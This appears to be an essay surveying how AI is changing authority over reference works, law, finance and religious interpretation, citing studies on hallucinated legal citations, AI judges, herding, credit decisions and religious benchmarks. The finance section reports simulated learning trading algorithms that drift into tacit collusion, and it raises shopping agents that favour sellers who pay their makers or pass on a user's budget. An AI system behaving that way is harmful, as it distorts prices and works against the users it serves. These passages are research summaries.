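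Grokipedia tries to replace human editors with an AI model. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles attributed to its model Grok, many of them adapted closely from Wikipedia and some nearly identical. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit articles directly, as they can on Wikipedia. The information is still stored in ordinary web pages with fixed wording rather than in the model's weights, but who decides what goes into those pages has changed. The number of articles is little evidence of how much people rely on them, since software can produce a million pages that nobody reads, and no court or school is bound to accept their content.

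### The three functions compared

The table applies the degrees of reliance to each function. For transmission, delegation means accepting an AI's answer without opening a source. For storage, it means letting AI decide what a reference work contains. The figures come from different years and populations, so they can't be added together or ranked.

| Function | Assistance | Delegation | Displacement |
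|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Widespread: 38% in six countries used AI for information in the past week, though some of them delegated | Common for search answers: 28% rarely or never clicked through in 2025. Rare as a main source of news: 1% | No known case of an AI answer counting as official notice of a law or decision |
| Processing | Widespread in drafting: a detector flagged about 9% of US newspaper articles in 2025, with the human share of the work unknown | Limited among the public: 14% used an agent for a real task in the past week. Hard to measure inside offices | Not measurable from surveys or text detectors |
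| Storage | Common: models search and summarise records that people keep elsewhere | Early examples, such as Grokipedia | No known official record that exists only in a model's weights |

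## Law: who drafts, interprets and decides

Statutes and judgments remain in official records outside AI systems, but lawyers, litigants and judges increasingly use those systems to work on them. Legal work includes drafting statutes, researching and arguing cases, interpreting the law and deciding cases. At each stage, doing the work is different from having the authority to give the result legal effect, so a large volume of machine-written text would not by itself confirm Harari's prediction that AI will take over law.

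### Drafting statutes

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI throughout lawmaking. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office would link the country's federal and local laws to court judgments and data on public services. AI would track the effects of the laws and suggest amendments. The Financial Times reported that the government expected to make laws 70 per cent faster.

Ministers rely on specialist drafters, so an AI that only words a bill does clerical work. An AI that suggests amendments has more influence, because it affects which laws are considered for change. In the Emirates, the cabinet and the rulers still have to approve a law. But the Federal National Council, which reviews bills, can only advise, so few people outside the government could stop a bad suggestion. The announced plan is for AI to assist officials, but this would become delegation if they got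 used to approving its suggestions unread.

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Ramiro Rosário, a councillor, had used the chatbot to draft a law that would stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters, and he told his colleagues only after the vote. The ordinance took effect because the council had voted for it, as it would have if an intern or a lobbyist had written the text.

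### Research and pleading

Lawyers have taken up AI quickly. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates (law students who work at firms over the summer) used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. People without lawyers use the same tools, often because they have no other help.

AI's best-known failure in law is the invented citation. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Legal citations follow a standard format, so a fake one is easy to generate, and no lawyer knows enough past cases to recognize every fake on sight.

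*AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, is a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). That is about five new entries a day, though some may be older decisions reported late. Hicks notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves.

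The true number of filings with invented material is certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) gives three reasons: courts miss many fakes, judges don't always mention the ones they find, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the legal databases. The count also can't show whether AI is becoming more or less reliable. If ten times as many filings used AI and five times as many contained invented cases, the count would grow fast even though the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases had halved.

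Retrieval reduces hallucinations but has not eliminated them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that use retrieval gave false or misleading answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The tools dated from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

Carelessness accounts for much of the rest. In a Louisiana case, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer had gone from using Claude for assistance to delegating the work to it, but the court still held him responsible.

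Fake cases are the easiest kind of AI error to catch, since anyone can look them up. To find out that a brief misdescribes a real case, someone has to read the case. An argument that hurts the client, which Hicks also lists among AI's mistakes, may never be noticed. Khan (2026), in *Knowledge Intermediaries*, thinks attention to fabricated footnotes distracts from a larger change, in which lawyers and academics stop doing their own research and reasoning. If she is right, better tools could reduce the number of fake citations in court filings while that change continued.

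An invented case can gain legal force if a judge adopts it. In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The order bound the parties until 2025, when the state's Court of Appeals vacated it. Invented cases can also enter legal databases when real opinions mention them. The companies that run the databases then have to decide how to display the invented cases, a problem that UNC Law Library examines.

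### Interpreting the words

American judges often ask what a word in a statute or contract would mean to an ordinary speaker of English. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a 2024 appeal, one question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom put the question to chatbots, and ChatGPT answered yes. In a separate opinion, he argued that models could help predict how ordinary people use words because they train on everything from novels to comment threads. The court decided the case on other grounds, so ChatGPT's answer did not affect the outcome. Newsom later described models as an auxiliary to dictionaries, which would make their role one of assistance.

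In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi tested how much such answers change when a dispute is reworded. He took five disputes from a paper by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who support the method and had tried 20 machine-written paraphrases. Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each dispute. A reliable interpreter should give every paraphrase the same answer, because the facts and the contract don't change. Choi found that the answers depended considerably on the wording, across several models and training methods, as Purushothama, Min and colleagues report in *Prompting from the bench* (2025).

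In a broader test of their own, Purushothama and colleagues gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked about each one in nine ways, for example whether the customer "is covered" or "is not covered". Models reached the same result across all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs. The inconsistency is less serious than this figure suggests, because some of the models were tiny and some of the questions had double negatives that would confuse a person too. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same result for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

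More than 1,300 American readers also judged the same disputes. At its best, with a cut-off tuned to the readers' answers, GPT-4 agreed with the majority 83 per cent of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61 per cent of the time.

GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But "prompt shopping" can work even if wording affects a model's answers only slightly. A lawyer can rephrase the question until the model gives the answer her client needs, then show the court only that answer.

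### Ambiguity collapse

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a problem that even a model that gave every paraphrase the same answer could cause. In ambiguity collapse, a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the process in which people would have argued about it.

Lawmakers leave many terms open, sometimes because they can't foresee every case and sometimes because they couldn't agree on anything narrower. Courts then define those terms gradually, case by case. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park and the first dispute concerns an ambulance. A cautious court can rule that ambulances may enter during emergencies without deciding about bicycles. When a cyclist's case reaches court, both sides argue from real facts, and the judge has to explain how a bicycle differs from an ambulance. A higher court may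 disagree. After some years the word has a detailed meaning that nobody could have written at the start. A model asked what "vehicle" means can settle ambulances, bicycles and prams in a few seconds, without hearing arguments from the people affected.

Human judges also settle ambiguities, because they have to decide cases, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ in three ways. Models are so cheap and convenient that one model's tendencies can affect a huge number of questions. People tend to treat a model's answer as final, whereas a colleague's opinion is more likely to start a discussion. A court's interpretation comes from identifiable judges through a procedure that allows appeal, while a chatbot's answer usually does not.

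The lack of a procedure is the most serious of these differences, though it matters least in the example discussed at length. When Newsom quoted a chatbot in a signed opinion, other judges and scholars could read his reasoning and criticize it, and many did. The risk is greater when officials apply a law without going to court. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book. The Bible is a borderline case under that wording. A librarian who noticed this might have asked the legislature what the wording meant, but a yes or no from the model doesn't show that the case is borderline.

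Better design could prevent some of this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system that judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to people, who may decide that the policy itself is unclear. The instability Choi found would then help identify cases that need a human decision.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Generative Misinterpretation*. They argue that anyone, or any computer, can put words on a page, but supporters of AI interpretation have not explained what would make a model's words a legitimate legal act. The explanation is fairly simple for a judge, who holds an office and has to answer for her reasons.

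### Experiments on AI judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes trial that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal had four versions, which differed in whether the materials portrayed the defendant as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or departed from it. Someone who only applied the law would respond to the precedent and ignore how the defendant was portrayed.

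In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o decided almost entirely by precedent, while the judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. The result for the judges is imprecise, because only about eight of the 31 saw each of the four versions of the case.

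Their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, reused an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. Participants had to choose whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident with connections to both states. Some sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. Others sat in South Dakota, where judges apply a looser standard and weigh the case's connections to each state. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time under both the rule and the standard, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes.

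The "every time" result depends on what counts as a mistake. Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that some of these may have been legitimate uses of discretion, which standards exist partly to give judges. The question was also narrow and technical. The results don't contradict Choi's, because he chose disputes over the meaning of words, where the law may have no single right answer. The models were also newer than the ones Choi tested, so comparing the experiments can't show how much of the difference in results came from the questions.

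Other studies also find that models are consistent. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. But a consistent model can still disagree sharply with another model, so running GPT-5 a thousand times is more like asking one judge repeatedly than asking many judges.

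Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along. For example, a seller promises a machine to one buyer for $100, and the buyer expects to make $20 from it. A second buyer offers $150. If the seller breaks the contract and pays the first buyer $20 in compensation, she keeps $130 and nobody loses money. Some legal scholars approve of such breaches, while others think promises should be kept. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach 100 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent. A court system that bought one of these models would also be choosing a theory of contract, perhaps without noticing.

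Posner doubts that the models' obedience to rules qualifies them to replace judges. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked whether anyone would want law students on the bench. He thinks judges' published reasons leave out much of how they decide, and models learn from those published reasons. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer either. An unsympathetic defendant might disagree with Posner, because the law entitles him to a decision based on the kind of reasons judges publish.

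### What judges use AI for

In December 2025 researchers at Northwestern University asked 502 randomly selected federal judges about AI, and 112 replied. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 61.6 per cent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4 per cent used one daily and another 17 per cent weekly. The most common use was legal research, at 30 per cent. Only two judges (1.8 per cent) said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to "make decisions".

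One news headline about the survey, *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026), therefore overstates the result, at least for late 2025. The headline fits some individual judges better. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, who co-wrote the survey, uses AI to prepare timelines and draft rulings. In England, Lord Justice Colin Birss said in 2023 that he had used ChatGPT in writing a judgment, which Avery (2026) treats as an early sign of AI in legal decisions. Birss had asked it to summarise an area of law he already knew, so he could tell that the paragraph it wrote was right.

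The survey probably misses some AI use in judges' offices. Judges with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply, and some weren't sure what their staff did. One judge described a law clerk who wrote a memo herself and then, out of curiosity, asked AI to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI memo, which she could compare with her own, were fake.

*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a possible next step called simulated judgments, in which the model helps write the opinion while the judge keeps final control and responsibility. Learned Hand, the drafting tool being tested in Los Angeles, is close to this.

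### Legal limits

Courts and legislatures have delegated work to AI models, though nobody has measured well how much, and there is no known case of either giving a model's output the force of law. Existing rules mostly prevent this. The US Constitution requires the president to nominate federal judges and the Senate to confirm them. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI legal personhood, so in those states an AI can't own property or bring a lawsuit in its own name. With these laws, the three states have answered the question about AI personhood that Harari put to leaders in Davos, but the laws don't stop a judge from signing any ruling a model drafts.

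The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Providers of such systems must manage their risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, fall outside the category. The Act's preamble states that humans must still make the final decision.

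High-risk systems are still legal, and the duties do not take effect until 2 December 2027, because an amendment postponed them from August 2026. Even then, outsiders will struggle to check the oversight, just as litigants in Los Angeles may be unable to tell how much of a ruling the judge wrote.

### Arbitration

Private arbitration has fewer of these barriers. The parties agree, often in advance, to let someone other than a court settle their dispute, and a court will usually enforce the result. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit that administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The AI drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it takes effect. As with the Los Angeles judges, how much of the decision is delegated to the AI depends on how carefully the arbitrator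 reads the draft.

The founders of a rival system, Arbitrus, want to go much further. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) describes a machine that automates the whole arbitration process. The founders, who are selling the system, say it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. If two companies agree to accept whatever the software produces, its output is the award. That would be about as close to displacement as law has come, although the authority would come from the contract, and a court would still have to act if the loser refused to pay.

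Two companies with lawyers can judge that bargain for themselves, but a customer who accepts an arbitration clause by clicking through an app's terms probably doesn't know she has agreed to arbitration. She would also have little chance of overturning a mistaken award, because under the Federal Arbitration Act a court can set an award aside for reasons such as corruption or evident bias, but generally not because the arbitrator got the law wrong.

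Gandall and colleagues expect cheap private adjudication to draw cases away from public courts over time. Arbitration awards are usually confidential and don't bind later courts. If most disputes over an unclear term went to arbitration, each customer would get an answer, but judges would have few chances to settle its meaning for everyone else.

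## Finance: prices, credit and payments

AI faces fewer legal obstacles in markets than in courts, because a trader can affect a price just by buying or selling, while a judge's ruling counts because of the office she holds. AI could trade alongside people, and everyone's orders would still set the price. More radically, a company or a state with a good enough system could plan production directly instead of relying on prices.

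### Planning with local knowledge

Hayek thought central planning would fail because no planner could gather the local knowledge people act on. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig ask whether he would still be right if AI could do all the mental work that people do. Much local knowledge is tacit, which means people have it but can't write it down. An example is a café manager's sense of what her neighbourhood enjoys. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI can increasingly extract such knowledge from sales data and transcripts and pass it to headquarters.

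The model has a headquarters and two local managers. The three first agree who will own the assets, such as the cafés and their ovens. Each then decides how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, such as learning local tastes. Finally, they divide the proceeds, partly according to what each could have earned without the others. A manager who owns her café could leave and still earn something, so she has more reason to learn about her customers. Headquarters can coordinate the cafés.

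Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that value, between 0 and 1, that she could get without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more when

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could get half the value alone, coordination has to multiply it by more than 2.5. But this result assumes that headquarters can obtain her knowledge. In the model's version of Hayek's argument, it can't, so nobody there knows how to run her café, and local ownership always produces more.

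Headquarters also has to process what it learns. With N managers, all alike, and a headquarters that can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can follow ten cafés needs a λ above 12, while one that can follow all 100 needs about 1.2.

Some companies centralised in this way long before language models. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's headquarters took over deciding what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say only that such trends are consistent with their argument. Walmart still buys from suppliers and sells to shoppers who can go elsewhere, and its plans depend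 on the resulting prices. Its growth is evidence that firms can get bigger within markets, but not that an economy could work without markets.

One objection, which comes from the model itself, is that central ownership can give managers less reason to learn anything new. AI can't collect knowledge that nobody bothered to acquire. Managers who expect headquarters to replace them may also keep what they know to themselves. And some knowledge doesn't exist until people trade. A manufacturer may not know how much tin it could do without until the price doubles. AI could perhaps predict the manufacturer's response fairly well from the long history of tin prices, but it would have no such history for a product nobody has sold before.

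A fair test of planning against markets is hard to design. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes a simulation whose planner has direct access to industries' inputs, capacities and labour needs, while its market traders don't use the same network of information. The paper acknowledges that this makes the comparison incomplete. Because the planner is given this information, a win for it wouldn't show that planners can solve the problem Hayek described, which is gathering knowledge dispersed among many people.

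In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that tacit knowledge is often held at headquarters. For example, a café chain's head office knows about marketing and supply, while many local decisions follow a manual. If AI made head-office skills available to everyone, the local manager might not need the chain. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow outwards, but expect the gains from coordination to favour the centre. Much depends on whether an independent café owner will be able to rent the same AI as the chain, which nobody can know yet.

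### What financial firms let AI do

Banks and investment firms use AI widely but seldom let it trade. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms. Of 196 firms, 86 per cent used AI. Among the 105 that answered the detailed questions, 80 per cent had deployed agents, but only 2 per cent had deployed any with broad autonomy. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes within a year.

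JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times*. Conventional algorithms have traded automatically for decades, and findings about AI agents don't cover them, so this doesn't mean that people place most trades by hand.

Firms depend on a small number of suppliers. The three largest cloud and computing companies account for 79 per cent of the relationships firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of model access for 54 per cent, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The corresponding figures in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) were 73 and 44 per cent, though a different set of firms answered. Each relationship counts equally in these percentages,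 whether the contract is for a minor tool or a system the whole bank needs. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76 per cent of industry respondents used OpenAI's models.

AI also influences markets by advising investors. Four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Only 40 per cent of consumers realise they have no recourse after acting on such a tool's advice. A bank's ban on AI trading doesn't affect this use, because investors still place the orders themselves.

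Regulators worry about many AI systems reacting alike. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading agents acting in unison could amplify price swings, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. Experiments can help show whether agents would act in unison.

### A herding game

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models play a trading game that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had earlier run with financial professionals. Players trade in turn. Each sees the price and the earlier trades, and gets a private clue about the asset's value that is right more often than not.

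Suppose the asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and each clue is right 70 per cent of the time. In the first case, the price is fixed at 50. Two players get good clues and buy. The third gets a bad clue, which cancels out one of the good ones, so she still values the asset at 70 and buys. Everyone after her reasons the same way and buys whatever their clue, so their trades reveal nothing. Economists call this an information cascade.

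In a working market, a dealer learns from each trade and raises the price to 70 after the first purchase and to about 84 after the second. The third player values the asset at 70, so she sells, and her sale reveals her bad clue. Following the crowd is profitable only when the price lags behind the information in earlier trades, for example because the dealer doubts that the buyers know anything. If the price had reached only 60, the third player should have bought.

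*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their private clues 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. Cascades occurred in 0 to 9 per cent of the models' decisions, compared with roughly 20 per cent of the professionals'. Hansen and Lee could get the models to follow the crowd where that was the best choice by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit. Other variations brought out some human-like biases.

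On this evidence, prices might carry more information if models replaced some of the professionals, because more trades would reveal what the trader knew. But each player in the game gets a separate clue, while traders who use one model to read the same company report may all get the same clue, including the same mistake. If three of them buy and the dealer treats their purchases as independent, he raises the price to about 93, when the evidence justifies only 70. This error occurs even though none of the three followed the crowd, and the dealer could avoid it only if he knew that they shared a model.

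*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that AI traders have pronounced behavioural tendencies, similar to people's, which together produce familiar market phenomena. This is less encouraging about how models behave, but it doesn't necessarily contradict Hansen and Lee, since a model could use a clue sensibly when it gets one and still form poor expectations of its own. No experiment has yet tested whether models herd more when markets are under stress, when herding would probably do the most harm.

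### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Prices also lose information when informed traders trade too little. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few informed traders compete, other people trade for reasons unrelated to that information, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders.

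Informed traders can gain by holding back. Suppose a share trades at £100, but two traders know it is worth £112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by £1, and both pay the final price.

| What the two traders do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 4,000 | £108 | £16,000 |
| Hold back | 3,000 | £106 | £18,000 |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 3,000 and 4,500 | £107.50 | £13,500 and £20,250 |

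Both do better by holding back than by competing, but each does better still by cheating. In a single round, the restraint should collapse.

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with algorithms that learn by trial and error over many rounds, a method called Q-learning. Each algorithm keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each order size is in each market situation. After a trade it updates the relevant entry:

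new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit + d × best estimate for the next situation).

Here a sets the speed of learning and d sets how much future profit counts. The algorithm usually places the order with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. Nobody programmed the algorithms to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate, yet they learned to earn more than traders who compete would.

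They did so in two ways. In markets with little unrelated trading, the algorithms learned to hold back while the price moved normally and to trade aggressively after a suspicious movement, which made cheating unprofitable. This doesn't work in noisier markets, because too many price movements have innocent causes.

The other route is a shared flaw in learning. When a large order loses money through bad luck, the algorithm lowers its estimate of that order's profit and stops choosing it, so it doesn't learn that such orders usually do well. After a lucky result, it repeats the order and soon corrects its estimate. Large orders have the most variable results, so algorithms that share this flaw all drift towards small ones.

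In the table, when the algorithms hold back, the price reaches £106 instead of £108, so it reflects half of the hidden £12 instead of two-thirds. Similar algorithms can therefore keep a price short of the true value, while similar readings of a company report can push it past that value. The effect should shrink if other informed traders enter the market, unless they use the same kind of algorithm.

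Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that these algorithms don't collude, because collusion means a secret agreement and they have none. Whether they collude matters for deciding if anyone has broken the law, but a price that stops at £106 is equally uninformative either way. A better reason for caution is that the results come from simulations of fairly simple algorithms, which don't show how often real trading systems behave this way.

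In both experiments, the AI models and algorithms place orders, and the market's response to those orders still determines the price.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

A loan refusal is one lender's decision about one applicant, unlike a market price, which combines many people's decisions. The applicant needs to know the reason to find out whether the lender made a mistake. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons.

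A traditional scorecard makes a refusal easy to explain, because it adds up points and the lender can list where the applicant lost the most. With more complex models, there isn't always a single reason. Suppose a model refuses people who have both a short credit history and a recent change of address, but accepts people with only one of these. Either fact could count as the reason, but a lender that names just one leaves out the other half of the rule.

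In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't reduce the score to an aid for human decision-making just by having an employee pass on the result.

The FCA wants British firms to be able to explain AI-supported decisions, but it accepts that a detailed technical explanation of a complex system may not always be possible. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the regulator wants customers to understand what part AI played, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. This information helps a customer complain, but it may not tell her what to change before she applies again. One way to check a stated reason, including one written by a language model, is to change the factor it names and rerun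 the application to see whether the decision changes.

### Agents that shop

Software already sets some prices without anyone checking each one. A ride-hailing app, for example, can calculate a fare from nearby demand. The company has delegated pricing to software, but the passenger can still refuse the fare. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse now let buyers delegate their side of the purchase too.

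AI agents that shop for people could make prices work better. Few people compare 40 shops before buying a kettle, but an agent easily can, so shops that charge too much would lose sales faster. However, if the agent favours sellers who pay its maker, sales will partly reflect those payments instead of what buyers want.

An agent may also hold information that sellers normally have to guess, such as the most its user is willing to pay. If a user tells her agent to spend up to £80 on a kettle and that figure reaches the seller's software, the seller could charge her £79 for a £50 kettle. This is a small-scale example of the transfer of local knowledge that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe, and it benefits whoever receives the knowledge.

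Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a joint statement on personal agents that four British regulators issued on 30 October 2026. The regulators said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation deploying it. They also asked businesses to consider how users authorise an agent's actions, how to disclose commercial interests that influence its recommendations, and how users can get redress.

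### Payment and the ledger

When an AI agent buys a £50 kettle, paying for it is a separate step from choosing it. If the shop and the buyer use different banks, the buyer's bank takes £50 from her account and the shop's bank credits the shop with what it is owed. The banks then settle with each other, often by moving money between their accounts at the central bank. Conventional software does this by the fixed rules of double-entry bookkeeping. A language model that was only usually accurate could not replace it, because the sums must always be right.

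Legal tender, a narrower idea, is money that the law recognises as a valid offer to pay a debt. If a chatbot forecasts that the pound will fall, thousands of people may sell pounds, but a £10 note will still pay a £10 debt in England.

A wrong ledger entry can take money from someone who did nothing, unlike a bad forecast, which loses money for those who act on it. AI can cause problems without changing the ledger's rules, because a ledger will accurately record a payment that the user never wanted. British banks generally have to refund payments that a customer did not authorise, but a customer who gave an AI agent her card and told it to restock the kitchen may have authorised the £400 coffee machine it bought. The FCA plans to work with industry and AI companies on a framework for such cases, covering agents' identity, the authority users delegate to them and who is accountable for what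 they do.

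## Religious texts and the authority to interpret them

No church can stop a believer from asking a chatbot what a verse means. Religious authorities depend on people accepting that some readings count for more than others, so Harari's prediction about religions of the book depends on why people accept those authorities. He said in Davos that in Judaism, humans have authority "only because we learn words in books" (All Israel News, *Bestselling Israeli author Harari warns AI will become Scripture's new master*). If that were right, a machine that knew every book should have the most authority.

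### Canon, chain and office

A scripture is more than stored words, partly because a community has decided which words belong to it. Catholic Bibles include the Second Book of Maccabees, which praises prayer for the dead. Protestants don't count the book as scripture, and most reject the practice. How often the passage appears in a language model's training data has no bearing on whether the book belongs in the Bible.

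Islam also relies on a chain of transmission, or isnad. A hadith, a report of something Muhammad said or did, traditionally comes with a list of narrators, each of whom heard it from the one before. Medieval scholars compiled biographies of thousands of narrators and downgraded a report if someone in the chain had a poor memory, or if two neighbouring narrators could never have met. Answers from a model's weights have no such chain. About Islam's *Can AI Be Used for Islamic Fatwas and Fiqh?* (2025) cites isnad as a reason AI can help people find and check information but can't replace a reliable authority on Islamic law.

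Religions differ over who may interpret their sacred texts. The Catholic Church reserves authoritative interpretation to its teaching office, which consists of the pope and the bishops in communion with him. A lay scholar's reading becomes Church teaching only if that office adopts it.

Judaism has no central authority to interpret its texts. Individual rabbis rule on the questions people bring them, and rabbinic sources distinguish these rulings from mere information. A passage in Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate* reserves the term *hora'ah*, or ruling, for a decision about an actual case. A student who is asked a theoretical question, such as whose opinion the law follows, may say what he thinks. A ruling also binds the person who asked for it. *Should You Pose Your Questions About Judaism to AI?* (Finegold, 2025) cites a Talmudic discussion which holds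 that once a sage has ruled something impure, the questioner may not ask another sage to declare it pure. Chatbot users face no such restriction and can ask the same question again.

In Islam, a mufti answers a believer's question with a fatwa, a statement of what Islamic law requires. A fatwa is not legally binding, as UMK's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* notes, and the questioner can usually consult someone else. Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's state fatwa authority, requires a mufti to be a legally accountable Muslim who is honest, upright and able to derive rulings. All three traditions require other qualifications in addition to learning.

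### How well models know the texts

AI models know a good deal of the religious law that rabbis study. For a project called HalachaBench, researchers gave 17 models 60 questions from the Israeli Chief Rabbinate's ordination exams, on subjects such as marriage, prayer and ritual purity. The best model scored about 80 out of 100 and others did considerably worse, according to Green Prophet's *Can AI be your new rabbi?* (2026). With only 60 questions, a score of 80 would have a margin of error of about ten points either way if each answer were marked right or wrong.

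Models can also reason about questions that no existing ruling answers. In *AI and Jewish Law*, the law professor Michael Broyde describes uploading sources to an earlier version of ChatGPT and asking it one such question. He was surprised by how well it reasoned, and when he asked for the opposing view, it identified the right point of dispute.

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions about the Quran, hadith and Islamic law. Average accuracy ranged from 39.8 to 93.8 per cent, and on the Quran questions from 32.4 to 99.3 per cent, so a believer's choice of chatbot matters a lot. Arabic-specific models did worse than the leading general ones. Multiple choice is easier than quoting from memory, because the right answer is among the options.

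Another test, *Visual Sanad* (2026), measured whether models detect invalid citations. It used 2,400 images of Quranic citations, about three-quarters of them invalid. GPT-4o accepted 14.89 per cent of the invalid ones and GPT-5.5 accepted none. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 4.72 per cent, or about 85 images, so a higher version number doesn't guarantee better detection. MiniCPM-V 4.5, a small open model, made confident mistakes on 74.5 per cent of all the images.

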